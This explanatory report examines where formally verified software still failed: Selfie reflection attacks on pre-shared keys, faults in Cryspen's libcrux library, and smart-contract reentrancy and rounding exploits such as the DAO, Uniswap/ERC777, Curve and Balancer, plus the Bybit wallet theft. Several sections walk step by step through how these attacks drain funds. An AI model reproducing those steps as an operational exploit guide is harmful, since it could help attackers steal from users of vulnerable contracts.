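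Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published an attack in 2019 for cases where that assumption is false, and named it Selfie. Suppose A and B are servers that back up each other's files, and either can open a connection to the other with the same key:

1. A, acting as a client, tries to open a connection to B.
2. An attacker on the network sends A's message back to A, which also accepts connections as a server.
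3. A's server side answers. It has the right key, so A's client side takes the answer to be from B.
4. A's client side completes the exchange, and the attacker sends that message back to A too.

A now treats its connection as one to B, but B has received nothing. The attacker doesn't learn the key and cannot read what A sends. But if A checks whether the other server has a copy of a file, A itself will answer yes and may then delete the only copy. Injective agreement fails because A has completed a run apparently with B, and B never took part.

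Drucker and Gueron traced the problem to a gap in the assumptions of the existing security proofs. The proofs hold for a key that only one client and one server use, each in a fixed role. In practice, people share keys more widely. Housley and colleagues mention group chats and cheap devices that all carry the same key. Giving each pair among 100 devices its own key would take 4,950 keys. When a group shares one key, an outsider can redirect a connection meant for one member to any other member. Selfie is the special case in which the connection goes back to the sender.

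One repair is to make the assumption true by limiting each key to a single client and a single server. The other is to change the protocol so that it assumes less, either by having the two sides exchange names once they are connected or by mixing both names into the calculation that produces the key they actually use. Lowe also repaired Needham and Schroeder's protocol by adding a name.

### The libcrux dispute

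All these protocols rely on code for encryption, hashing and signatures, and researchers have verified much of it. Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH use Libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, according to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026). Libcrux includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, a method for signing messages, both designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

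*Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes the guarantee as functional correctness plus freedom from panics, which are errors that stop a Rust program. The tool hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language with a built-in prover. Ho and colleagues report that the proofs cover ML-KEM, the hash function SHA-3 and parts of ML-DSA.

In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of Arm computer. Some Arm processors have an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, and libcrux has a software substitute for those that lack it. The substitute passed the wrong arguments, so SHA-3 gave wrong results, and so did ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which depend on it. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) describes the substitute as unverified, so the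 fault was not in a model that a proof relied on.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) used this case to accuse Cryspen of overselling its proofs. Symbolic Software, which sells security audits, also reported five more faults in Cryspen's libraries. One of them, like KRACK, causes nonces to be reused. The hpke-rs library builds each nonce from a 32-bit message counter, which returns to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages. The code did check for this, but it compared the counter with a limit far larger than any 32-bit number, so the check could never trigger.

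Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan (2026) accepted responsibility for the faulty substitute, which had never run on the Arm machines used for testing. Bhargavan also acknowledged a fault in an unverified wrapper around older verified code, but did not discuss hpke-rs, and stressed that the guarantees extend only to verified modules and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

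Bhargavan supported this with the record of HACL*, an earlier library with about 245,000 lines of verified F* code and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified part. Fonseca and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Verdi.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors, all in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. The simplest is a rounding mistake in decompression, which multiplies a d-bit number x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding this way requires adding half the divisor before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the opposite operation, compression. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

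The specification's formula is certainly wrong, but Symbolic Software overstates the error when it says that the formula differs from the standard on every input for the values of d it lists. For d = 11, the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. The second error is that the specification adds two quantities without first converting them to the same form, much like adding miles to kilometres. The third is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit.

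For both specification errors, the Rust code was correct, so it could not have been proved to match the specification, and an attempt to check such a proof should have exposed the mistakes. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's build settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them, while a status page listed the modules as verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must be verified again before it goes into the library. Symbolic Software searched the library's automated builds and found none that enabled the checks for the module containing the false lemma.

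A few days later Symbolic Software (2026) reported another wrong specification, for multiplication in ML-DSA. It made some of the axioms about AVX2 instructions false. These instructions, found on Intel and AMD processors, handle several numbers at once. Any proof that relied on the false axioms did not establish that the code was correct, even if it was.

| Fault | Location | Effect on the running program |
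|---|---|---|
| Substitute for an Arm instruction | Unverified code | Wrong keys and signatures |
| Counter in hpke-rs | Unverified code | Nonces repeat after 4.3 billion messages |
| Missing size check in ML-DSA | Unverified code | Accepts signatures that the standard rejects |
| Two wrong formulas for ML-KEM | Specification | None |
| False lemma for ML-KEM | Proof that the default build did not check | None reported |
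| Wrong multiplication in ML-DSA | Model of processor instructions | None reported |

In *Verification Theatre*, a paper from Symbolic Software, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen faults. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi places the other four, the specification and proof errors described above, in "formally verified specification and proof code". Bhargavan's claim therefore stands on one narrow point, since none of the thirteen is a case in which running code with a checked proof gave a wrong answer.

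The critics have a stronger case about the label "verified". A specification is part of the trusted computing base, and a module whose proof nobody has checked is not verified, even if its status page lists it as verified. People choosing a library cannot easily discover this. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the projects differed in how clearly they stated the scope of their proofs and how consistently they ran them.

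Bhargavan has since promised more precise documentation, and Cryspen's *Security Policy* commits the company to issuing an advisory for every release that includes bug fixes from February 2026 on. In May 2026 RustSec (2026), which publishes security advisories for Rust, reported that libcrux's AVX2 code could accept a forged ML-DSA signature if an attacker had also created the verification key. This case is harder to classify because RustSec did not state whether that code had been verified.

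### Checking the models of instructions

Fast cryptographic code depends on special processor instructions, and a prover can reason about them only if somebody has written a model of what they do. Many of these models don't exist yet. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that one automated verification effort lacked models for 813 library functions, 721 of which were internal compiler operations for processing several numbers at once.

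Ho and colleagues wrote such descriptions to verify parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library for Windows. They produced 133 models, most of them for individual instructions. They wrote 122 of these in ordinary Rust, usually translating line by line from the manufacturer's manual, so they could run the models beside the real instructions and compare the results. The other 11 are axioms, which nobody can run, so they depend on careful reading of the manual. A similar comparison would probably have exposed the faulty substitute in libcrux, which should give the same results as the Arm instruction it replaces.

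In the work on SymCrypt, a proof did catch a mistake. Ho and colleagues were verifying an existing Rust version of FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on keys, and found the mistake in a function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers. The function should return 255 if the lists are equal and 0 if they differ. The faulty version collected all the differing bits into one number, subtracted 1, discarded the lowest 8 bits and returned the next 8. It should have discarded 16. If the collected number was 512, for example, subtracting 1 gave 511, and discarding 8 bits left 1 instead of 0. FrodoKEM uses this comparison to reject tampered messages, and with the wrong result it could return a value that depends on a secret. The theorem for the function could not be proved until the 8 was changed to 16.

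## How does reentrancy defeat a proof about a smart contract?

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It can hold money and pay it out automatically. On Ethereum, the blockchain in all the cases below, each contract has its own stored data, which only its own functions can change. A contract can also call another contract's functions, which is known as an external call. The caller waits while the other contract runs, and the other contract may call it again before finishing, which is known as a callback. Reentrancy occurs when a program receives a new call before it has finished an earlier one.

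Most of the verified programs in earlier sections relied on libraries, disks and processors that nobody had designed to attack them. An Ethereum contract that pays people has to run strangers' code, because sending coins to another contract calls a function in that contract. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (Bräm, Eilers and colleagues, 2021) points out that this code is often unverified and possibly hostile. A proof can assume only that this code obeys the rules Ethereum enforces.

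### A vault that pays too early

Suppose a vault contract holds 100 coins and owes its depositors 100, including 10 to a depositor, M. Its withdrawal function looks up the caller's balance, pays out that amount, and then sets the balance to zero. The desired guarantee is that the contract always holds at least as many coins as it owes.

The guarantee is easy to prove if a payment only moves coins. After M withdraws, the vault holds 90 coins and owes 90. The same reasoning applies to every depositor and amount, so no series of withdrawals can leave the vault owing more than it holds.

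But M may be a contract that responds to a payment by calling the withdrawal function again:

| Step | Coins held | Coins owed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| The first call finds that the vault owes M 10, and pays | 90 | 100 |
| M calls again. The record still shows 10, so the second call pays too | 80 | 100 |
| The second call sets M's record to zero | 80 | 90 |
| The first call resumes and sets the record to zero again | 80 | 90 |

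M has received 20 coins instead of 10, and the vault can no longer pay everyone. With more callbacks, M could have emptied it.

In the notation A, S ⊢ G, S is the vault's code and G is the statement that the coins the vault holds cover the coins it owes. The assumptions A include a frame condition that a payment changes the vault's coin count by only the amount paid and changes nothing else in the vault. The proof is valid, but M's code makes the frame condition false.

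The remedy is to set M's record to zero before paying, so that the vault owes M nothing when the second call arrives. Programmers call this order checks-effects-interactions, because a function first checks the request, then updates its own data, and only then calls anyone else. When M's code starts to run, the vault already holds 90 coins and owes 90, so the guarantee holds at the start of any callback. *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny* (2022) notes that a tool can check from the program's text alone whether external calls come last.

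Some functions need the result of an external call before they can continue, so the call can't come last. Such a function can instead use a lock, which is a stored flag that it sets when it starts and clears when it finishes. If the flag is already set, the function doesn't run.

The best-known reentrancy attack exploited the same mistake as the vault's. In 2016, an attacker took about $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum. Most users then agreed to rewrite the ledger's history to recover the money.

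### What a prover assumes about an unknown call

A prover can't examine every contract that might call the vault, because people can publish new ones at any time. It needs a component specification for the unknown code, and there are three common choices:

| Assumed effect of the call | Assumption about callbacks | Does the faulty vault pass? |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from an arbitrary reply | They change nothing | Yes |
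| Any effect on other contracts, none on the caller's data | They leave the caller's data as it was | Yes |
| Any effect on any contract | They may do anything, including things the caller's own code never could | No |

Letting data take any value in this way is called havoc. The Certora Prover, a commercial tool for verifying smart contracts, names the three choices NONDET, HAVOC_ECF and HAVOC_ALL. By default, it applies NONDET to unknown calls that are declared read-only and HAVOC_ECF to ordinary unknown calls. ECF stands for "effectively callback-free". With these defaults, the prover can report that the faulty vault always covers its debts. The report would be correct under the assumption that callbacks do no harm, but someone would have to establish that separately.

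The checker built into the compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, accounts for callbacks. *SolCMC*, which describes the checker, lists this as one benefit of building it into the compiler. In an example from the Ethereum Foundation (2021), a function records the value of a variable x, calls an unknown contract, and then asserts that x is unchanged. The assertion can fail because the calling contract also has a public function that sets x, and the unknown contract may call it.

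The checker can also show how an attack would proceed. The Ethereum Foundation's *SMTChecker and Synthesis of External Functions* (2021) gives a contract with two variables, x and y, that start at zero. One public function adds 1 to x and another adds 1 to y. A third function calls an unknown contract and then asserts that x is below 3 or y is below 1. The checker reports that the assertion fails with x = 3 and y = 1, which the unknown contract can produce with four callbacks.

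This caution leads to false alarms. In the GitHub bug report *SMTChecker* (2024), a user complained that the checker could not tell which variables a low-level call would change. The reply was that the checker has to allow for more behaviour than the program has, since otherwise it might miss a real fault. A user who gets many such warnings may be tempted to switch to a less cautious assumption about callbacks, which would also hide the real faults.

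### When callbacks make no difference

In many contracts, callbacks are harmless and a prover can ignore them. *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts* (Grossman, Abraham and colleagues, 2017) calls such contracts effectively callback-free. An execution is effectively callback-free if some execution without callbacks would take the contract from the same starting state to the same final state. A contract is effectively callback-free if all its possible executions are.

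The faulty vault fails this test because it went from holding 100 and owing 100 to holding 80 and owing 90, which no series of uninterrupted withdrawals can do. The corrected vault passes because M's second call pays nothing, so the result is the same as if M had waited for the first call to finish.

Grossman and colleagues proved that an effectively callback-free contract can be verified using a much simpler model, which replaces every external call with an arbitrary reply that changes none of the contract's data. The model can reach every state in which the real contract can be left once all calls have finished. Anything proved about all the model's states therefore holds for those states of the real contract, no matter what contracts other people publish later.

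They tried this in Dafny on a small version of the DAO's contract, both with and without the fix. When they allowed the payment to change any of the contract's data, Dafny could prove neither version correct. When they had Dafny assume that the payment left the relevant data unchanged, the proof succeeded, but the assumption also hid the DAO's bug. The theorem justifies that assumption for the fixed contract. The original contract would meet its specification only on a blockchain that blocked every execution violating the condition, which Ethereum does not do.

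No algorithm can decide for every contract whether it meets the condition, but Grossman and colleagues found a method for checking a stricter version in contracts whose data can take only finitely many values. If such a contract has a violation at any depth of nested calls, it also has one with just one call inside another. The researchers also wrote a monitor that checks each execution as it happens, and ran it on Ethereum's history up to 30 March 2017. Of about 81 million executions, 128,670 contained callbacks and 3,315 violated the condition, 3,296 of them in the DAO's own contract. The monitor added about 3.4% to the running time.

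The researchers also checked a later period and found that, of about 100 million executions, the monitor would have blocked only 10 legitimate ones. Some of these came from contracts that used a stored variable as a lock. This is good evidence that such a monitor would rarely interfere with legitimate use, but weaker evidence that other contracts were safe, because the monitor detects only attacks that somebody has carried out, and attempting an attack costs money.

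Other contracts use callbacks on purpose. Under the token standard ERC1363, a customer authorises a payment, the token contract notifies the seller, and the seller calls back to collect the money, all in one transaction. Such a contract is not effectively callback-free, so tools that assume that property cannot verify it.

Bräm and colleagues built a tool called 2vyper that handles these contracts. It allows any callback but relies on the rule that only a contract's own code can change its data. The tool divides each function into segments at its external calls. For example, if no segment can reopen an auction that has ended, callbacks can't reopen it either, because they only run more segments. For a lock, the user proves that every function leaves the contract's data unchanged if the lock is set when the function starts. The prover can then treat the data as fixed while a function that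 holds the lock waits for an external call to return.

For the vault, this method requires that the coins held cover the coins owed whenever a stranger's code starts to run. The faulty vault holds 90 and owes 100 at that moment, so its proof fails. The corrected vault can be proved correct without assuming that callbacks are harmless. 2vyper verified most of the contracts in the study in 5 to 25 seconds, but a user has to think of the right conditions first.

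### Uniswap and a token that calls back

Uniswap is an exchange where people trade against a pool of two assets instead of with each other. In its first version, launched in 2018, each pool held one kind of token and ether, Ethereum's own currency. The price came from the rule that no trade could reduce the amount of ether multiplied by the number of tokens.

The company Runtime Verification wrote a formal specification of this rule in 2018 and proved results about the rounding errors from whole-number arithmetic. Its specification models each trade as a single step from the old amounts to the new ones. The work covered the exchange formula, so it did not establish how Uniswap's program would behave with every possible token.

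Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 100 tokens, with no trading fee. Someone who sells 25 tokens receives 20 ether, which keeps the product of the two balances at 10,000 (80 × 125). Selling another 25 tokens brings only about 13.3 ether, because the pool now has less ether and more tokens.

Uniswap's program paid the ether first and then asked the token contract to collect the seller's tokens. With most tokens that follow the ERC20 standard, nothing else could happen in between. The ERC777 standard, however, lets the seller register a function that the token contract calls before it moves the tokens. OpenZeppelin's *Exploiting an ERC777-token Uniswap Exchange* (2019) demonstrates the resulting attack:

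1. The attacker sells 25 tokens, and the pool pays 20 ether.
2. Before the tokens move, the token contract calls the attacker's function, which starts a second sale of 25 tokens.
3. The pool now has 80 ether but still appears to have only 100 tokens, so it pays 16 ether for the second sale instead of 13.3.
4. Both sets of tokens arrive, leaving the pool with 64 ether and 150 tokens.

The product has fallen from 10,000 to 9,600, although the program applied the formula correctly each time to the figures it had. The formula keeps the product from falling only if the pool finishes one trade before it calculates the next, and ERC777 made that assumption false.

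The security company ConsenSys Diligence had warned of this in its audit more than a year before the theft. It reported that an attacker could use some tokens, such as ERC777 tokens, to steal a pool's money. Zealynx, another security company, reports that the auditors rated the problem "Major". The auditors also noted that Uniswap already held more than $300,000, which suggested that nobody yet knew of an easy attack. Uniswap publicly acknowledged the problem, and OpenZeppelin released working attack code in July 2019.

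*Uniswap V3* (Rex, 2021) records that an attacker used reentrancy to take 1,278 ether from a pool on 18 April 2020. The pool traded imBTC, an ERC777 token backed by bitcoin. Uniswap's developers could not correct contracts that were already running, and anyone could open a pool for any token. In practice, each pool's users had to check for themselves the assumption that tokens don't call back.

Uniswap's second version added a lock against reentrancy. Uniswap's *Audits* states that six engineers reviewed and formally verified crucial parts of that version between January and April 2020. Their proofs assumed a token that behaves like Uniswap's own, so they do not automatically apply to a pool with any other token. The engineers also did not prove the part of the trading function that calls code the user chooses, because their prover could not continue past an unknown call. They examined that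 part by hand.

Bräm and colleagues later used 2vyper to prove that the first version's exchange contract moves ether and tokens as their specification requires. The proof relies on a standard ERC20 interface for the token. It applies to a particular pool only if the pool's token satisfies the conditions they attached to that interface, which takes more than having functions with the right names.

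### A safe payment that nearly became unsafe

Each instruction on Ethereum uses some gas, a unit of computation that users pay for. A call that runs out of gas fails, and Ethereum cancels its effects. Solidity's transfer command gives the recipient 2,300 gas. Under the 2018 rules, that was enough to log a payment, but changing stored data took at least 5,000. The recipient had too little gas for a callback that changed anything, so many programmers treated the command as safe against reentrancy. For the same reason, a prover could model it as a plain transfer of funds.

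Some contracts depended entirely on this limit. Grossman and colleagues examined a rock-paper-scissors game written for teaching and found five paths through its code where a callback might have caused trouble without the gas limit.

Ethereum's Constantinople upgrade, planned for January 2019, would have made some of these callbacks affordable. It reduced the cost of changing stored data to 200 gas if the same transaction had already changed that data. Consider a contract that divides a deposit of 100 coins between two accounts according to a stored percentage, and suppose one person controls both accounts:

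1. The attacker sets the first account's share to 100% and requests payment in the same transaction.
2. The contract transfers 100 coins to the first account.
3. That account's code calls back and changes its share to 0%, which now costs little enough to fit within the limit.
4. The contract calculates the second account's share as 100% and transfers another 100 coins, which belong to other depositors.

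Under the old rules, step 3 would have run out of gas, and the second account would have received nothing. Security researchers published the problem shortly before the upgrade was due, and Ethereum's developers postponed the upgrade. It took effect on 28 February 2019 without the price change.

The assumption was true when programmers relied on it, but a change to the platform would have made it false for contracts that they could no longer edit. Bräm and colleagues advise against relying on gas limits for this reason. A proof that depends on a gas limit should state the limit and the gas costs it assumes, so that people planning an upgrade can see what they would break.

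### Locks that Vyper compiled wrongly

Curve is an exchange for assets of nearly equal value, and many of its pools are written in Vyper, a language with a built-in reentrancy lock. The programmer marks a function as non-reentrant and names its lock. Functions that use the same name should share one lock, so that nobody can make a deposit or start another withdrawal while a withdrawal is in progress.

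Versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 of the Vyper compiler gave each function its own lock, even when the contract used the same lock name for several functions. An attacker who received control during a withdrawal couldn't call the withdrawal function again, but could call a different function that should have been locked. Veschetti, Bubel and Hähnle (2024) call this cross-function reentrancy.

The developers introduced this fault while fixing another. In version 0.2.14, the compiler could store a lock in the same place as other data, as it did with a management fee in one contract. According to Vyper's post-mortem, the developers moved the locks to fix this, but removed the code that reused an existing lock when a name appeared again. They never tested whether one function could be entered while another with the same lock name was running, although shared names exist only to prevent that.

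Version 0.3.1 corrected the mistake, and its developers added the missing test. One of the two changes described the problem as wasted storage space and did not mention security. The developers did not realise that contracts already in use were at risk, so they did not notify the projects that ran them. On 30 July 2023 attackers exploited several Curve pools that sent ether before they had finished updating their data. *Explained* (Behnke, 2023) estimates that the attackers took about $70 million, or $52 million excluding money that friendly hackers secured first.

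Vyper's post-mortem does not mention a formal proof about any of the affected pools, so this is not a known failure of a verified contract. But a proof about a pool's source code could easily have failed in the same way, because it would have relied on the language's description of the lock, which the compiled contract did not match. A lock written by hand as an ordinary variable, as in Bräm and colleagues' auction example, would have avoided this particular bug. Verifying the compiled code instead removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, but Bräm and colleagues warn that specifications become much more complicated at that level.

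### Reentry through another contract

Even a correctly compiled lock protects only the functions that check it. Many applications consist of several contracts, and an attacker's code may run after one has updated its data but before another has. Proving that the contracts stay consistent requires assumptions about the code in each one.

Bräm and colleagues illustrate this with an auction that takes bids in tokens. The auction records what it owes, while a separate token contract records how many tokens the auction holds. Suppose the auction holds 100 tokens, owes 30 to A and 40 to B, who have both been outbid, and keeps 30 for the highest bid. It has a function that shares any surplus among earlier bidders, and that function has no lock.

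A asks for a refund. The auction sets A's record to zero and calls the token contract to transfer 30 tokens. This token contract temporarily sets the sender's balance, here the auction's, to zero during a transfer, perhaps in a clumsy attempt to prevent reentrancy, and then notifies B. If B now calls the surplus function, the auction appears to hold no tokens while it owes B 40 and needs 30 for the highest bid. The function calculates a surplus of −70 and adds −35 to each bidder's record, so B's refund drops from 40 tokens to 5.

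The token contract restores the correct balance before it finishes, so a component specification that described only the result of a transfer would be true but would miss the problem. The specification also has to cover what other contracts can observe during the transfer. Bräm and colleagues add such conditions to the token's interface, along with a rule that only an account's owner can reduce its balance. Every contract whose data the guarantee mentions must then be verified.

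An attacker can exploit a temporary inconsistency even by calling a function that changes nothing. ChainSecurity's *Curve LP Oracle Manipulation* (2022) describes such an attack, known as read-only reentrancy. People who put assets into a Curve pool receive shares, and a public function calculates each share's value by dividing the pool's total value by the number of shares. Lending services use this figure to decide how much someone may borrow against their shares.

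Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 100 units of stETH, a token of about the same value, and has issued 200 shares. Each share is worth 1. Someone who owns half the shares withdraws:

| Moment | Ether | stETH | Shares | Reported value of a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 |
| After the pool cancels the shares and sends ether | 50 | 100 | 100 | 1.50 |
| After the pool sends stETH | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 |

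In the table, the pool's value is a simple sum, which is close to Curve's own calculation. Sending the ether runs the recipient's code. While that code runs, an attacker can offer some remaining shares to a lending service as security and borrow against a value that is 50% too high. Curve's locks on every function that changes the pool's data worked, but the function that reports the value had no lock because reading data seemed harmless.

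ChainSecurity privately warned Curve and the affected services in April 2022. It estimated that an attacker could realistically double the reported value for the main pool of ether and stETH, which put more than $100 million at risk. The services could not read Curve's lock directly, so most of them first called a Curve function that changes data. That call fails if the lock is set, and a failure means the price should not be trusted. ChainSecurity recommends that new contracts make their locks readable or also apply them to read-only functions.

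A proof about a lending service would probably treat the reported value as correct. That assumption is almost always true, but it is false in the middle of a withdrawal, when an attacker can choose to act. On 9 February 2023, four months after ChainSecurity published the details, the lending service dForce lost $3.7 million to this kind of attack on a price from Curve. CertiK's *Curve Conundrum* lists the weakness as outside the scope of an audit from two years earlier.

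## Which exploited smart contracts had been formally verified, and what had been proved?

It is hard to find out whether an exploited contract had a proof, because Ethereum users mostly see the word "verified" applied to published source code. Block explorers, websites for looking up contracts and payments, label a contract "Verified" when somebody has published source code that matches it, which requires no proof. *Verifying smart contracts*, a guide on ethereum.org, distinguishes this source code verification from formal verification and notes that people who speak of contract verification usually mean the first.

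*Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit* (2023) describes how Etherscan, Sourcify and Blockscout compile a contract's published source and compare the result with the bytecode, the low-level instructions stored at the contract's address on the blockchain. The services don't check what the code does, so a contract that lets its author take every deposit can still be labelled verified. Sourcify warns users in *What is source code verification?* that a verified contract is not necessarily safe. Comments and variable names usually leave no trace in the bytecode, so a dishonest author can publish source with misleading comments and still get the label, unless the service also compares a fingerprint of the original files.

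An audit is a review by specialists that may involve no proofs, so an audited contract has not necessarily been formally verified. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) examined 218 attacks and found that 105 hit projects with at least one earlier public audit. Those 105 attacks account for about 55% of the $7.76 billion lost, but the figures don't show how many of the projects had proofs.

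A contract belongs among the verified ones only if a verification report identifies the code. By that test, only the first of these four well-known cases is a clear example of attackers exploiting verified code:

| Case | Formal verification | What failed | Loss | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer V2, November 2025 | Certora verified parts of the exploited pool contract in 2022 | No known rule stopped trades from lowering the value of a pool's shares | About $128 million | Partial recovery, then a proposal to close |
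| Bybit's Safe wallet, February 2025 | Reports cover versions 1.0.0 and 1.5.0, but Bybit used 1.1.1 | Signers approved a transaction that their screens did not show | About $1.5 billion | Bybit covered its customers' losses |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | No report known | An attacker compromised the only off-chain signer | $292 million | The attacker used the stolen tokens as security for loans |
| Edgeware, 2019 | No report known | Programmers assumed that a new account is always empty | No theft reported | Edgeware deployed a corrected contract |

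### Balancer's rounding error

Balancer is an exchange like Uniswap, but its pools can hold more than two assets. In version 2, one contract called the Vault keeps the tokens of every pool, and each pool has its own contract for setting prices. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained many of Balancer's Composable Stable Pools. These pools hold assets of nearly equal value, such as ether and tokens that represent staked ether (ether deposited to help run the blockchain), and also let people trade the pool's own shares. The security company Cyvers estimated the loss at about $128 million, according to Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025).

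Balancer's public list of security reviews shows that Certora, the company behind the Certora Prover, examined the Vault in April 2021 and the Composable Stable Pool in September 2022. The list links the second review to version 5 of the pool, and ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack* reports that version 5 pools suffered most of the losses. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) specifies the exact state of the code reviewed and the three files in scope. It states that the prover showed the contracts to be correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written.

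Three days after the attack, Certora (2025) reported that the rules proved in 2022 concerned the supply of pool shares, parity between the assets, and limits on the amplification parameter, which controls how steady the pool keeps its prices.

The attackers exploited the way the pool rounded numbers. Ethereum contracts calculate in whole units, and one ether is 10¹⁸ of them. To compare different tokens, the pool multiplies each amount by a scaling factor that includes the token's exchange rate. Suppose one unit of staked ether is worth 1.058 units of ordinary ether, and a trader asks for exactly 17 staked units. These are worth 17 × 1.058 = 17.986 ordinary units, but the pool rounds this down to 17 and charges for 17, so the trader gets a discount of more than 5%. On a trade of ten ether, the same rounding costs the pool less than one unit in 10¹⁹.

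A trader can repeat the trick by choosing amounts that lose almost nothing on the way back:

| Trade | Ether units in pool | Staked units in pool | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 41.16 |
| Trader takes exactly 17 staked units and pays 17 ether units | 37 | 3 | 40.17 |
| Trader takes exactly 19 ether units and pays 18 staked units | 18 | 21 | 40.22 |
| Trader takes exactly 17 staked units and pays 17 ether units | 35 | 4 | 39.23 |

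The number of shares has not changed, so each share has lost almost 5% of its value. The table adds up the tokens, whereas Balancer's formula also raises a token's price as it becomes scarce.

A real pool holds vastly more than 40 units, so the attackers first had to shrink it. Balancer lets a trader combine many trades and pay only the net amount at the end, which made the following sequence possible:

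1. The attacker sells the pool a large number of its own shares, without yet having them, and takes nearly all its tokens in return.
2. The attacker trades back and forth in tiny amounts until the rounding has pushed down the value of a share.
3. The attacker buys the shares back at the lower price, settles the account and keeps the remaining tokens.

If the first step brings in 1,000 ether and the share price then halves, the third step costs about 500.

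The proof lacked a necessary property, such as "no series of trades can lower the value of a share". Without it, a pool can satisfy rules about share supply, parity and amplification while every trade slightly lowers the value of a share. The rounding function is in a shared helper file, outside the three that Certora listed, but this matters less because a prover checking a rule about trades would have had to analyze that file anyway.

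Balancer's programmers also acknowledged, in a comment beside the rounding code, that some amounts ought to round the other way, but they wrote that the effect should be minimal. That assumption was reasonable for a pool of normal size but failed once an attacker had emptied the pool. None of the rules that Certora describes depends on it, so its failure did not make a proved statement inapplicable. But the assumption may explain why nobody wrote the missing rule.

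Balancer had been warned about rounding errors in 2023, when a researcher reported a different flaw that could have drained other Balancer pools. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* says Balancer paid a reward of $1 million, its highest ever. For version 3 of Balancer, Certora describes a rule that a trader cannot gain from a swap, which is much closer to what version 2 needed. It is less certain that a prover could have established such a rule for version 2, because automatic provers have trouble with long chains of multiplication and division. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says the usual advice to always round in the protocol's favour is no longer enough to catch the rarer cases.

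Balancer recovered part of the money. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, counted about $8 million in rescued funds. Roughly half came from pools that Certora had helped Balancer empty before attackers could reach them. StakeWise, which issues one of the affected tokens, separately rescued about $19.7 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives a total of about $45 million, which may include recoveries from projects that had copied Balancer's code.

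In September 2026 Marcus Hardt, the head of Balancer Labs, proposed closing the exchange and distributing its $9 million treasury. Harrison (2026), in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*, reports that Hardt had underestimated how much the attack would continue to deter people. Balancer held over $3 billion of its users' assets at its peak in 2021 and $58 million at the time of the proposal.

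### What Bybit's signers saw and what they signed

Safe is a wallet contract that holds money and carries out a transaction only when enough of its owners have signed. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept part of its reserves in a Safe wallet. On 21 February 2025 attackers took about $1.5 billion from that wallet, which *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* puts at 18.4% of all the losses it counted.

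Two verification reports cover Safe, but neither covers version 1.1.1, which Bybit used. Runtime Verification's *Formal Verification Results* identifies the code behind the proofs for version 1.0.0. Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) covers more than 40 contracts in a much later version, which Certora verified and audited in the weeks before the theft. Calling Bybit's wallet "formally verified" is therefore inaccurate, though specialists had carefully studied a similar design.

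The attackers did not need a fault in the contract. They had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the program behind Safe's website, so that it behaved differently for Bybit's wallet:

1. Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer, and the website showed the signers the correct address and amount.
2. The website sent a different transaction to the small hardware devices that hold the signers' keys. These devices did not show the transaction in a form that people could easily check, and the signers approved it.
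3. The wallet contract checked the signatures, which were genuine, and carried out the transaction.
4. The transaction made the wallet run the attackers' code on the wallet's own data. A Safe stores the address of the program it runs, and the code replaced that address with the address of the attackers' program.
5. The new program let the attackers withdraw everything without any further signatures.

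If someone had proved that version 1.1.1 carries out only transactions that enough owners have signed, that guarantee would have held throughout the theft. The owners wanted a stronger guarantee, that the wallet carries out only transactions they intend. The stronger guarantee follows from the first only if owners sign what they mean to sign, and the altered website made that environment assumption false.

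A Safe can also have modules, add-on programs with permission to move its money without the owners' signatures. A proof that covers only signatures doesn't protect against a faulty module. On 1 June 2026 an attacker stole from dozens of Safes belonging to customers of Gnosis Pay, a payment card service. According to CertiK, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Gnosis Pay Security Breach and Smart Contract Vulnerabilities Analyzed in New Report*, the fault was in a module meant to delay payments so that users could cancel them. There is no sign that anyone had formally verified that module.

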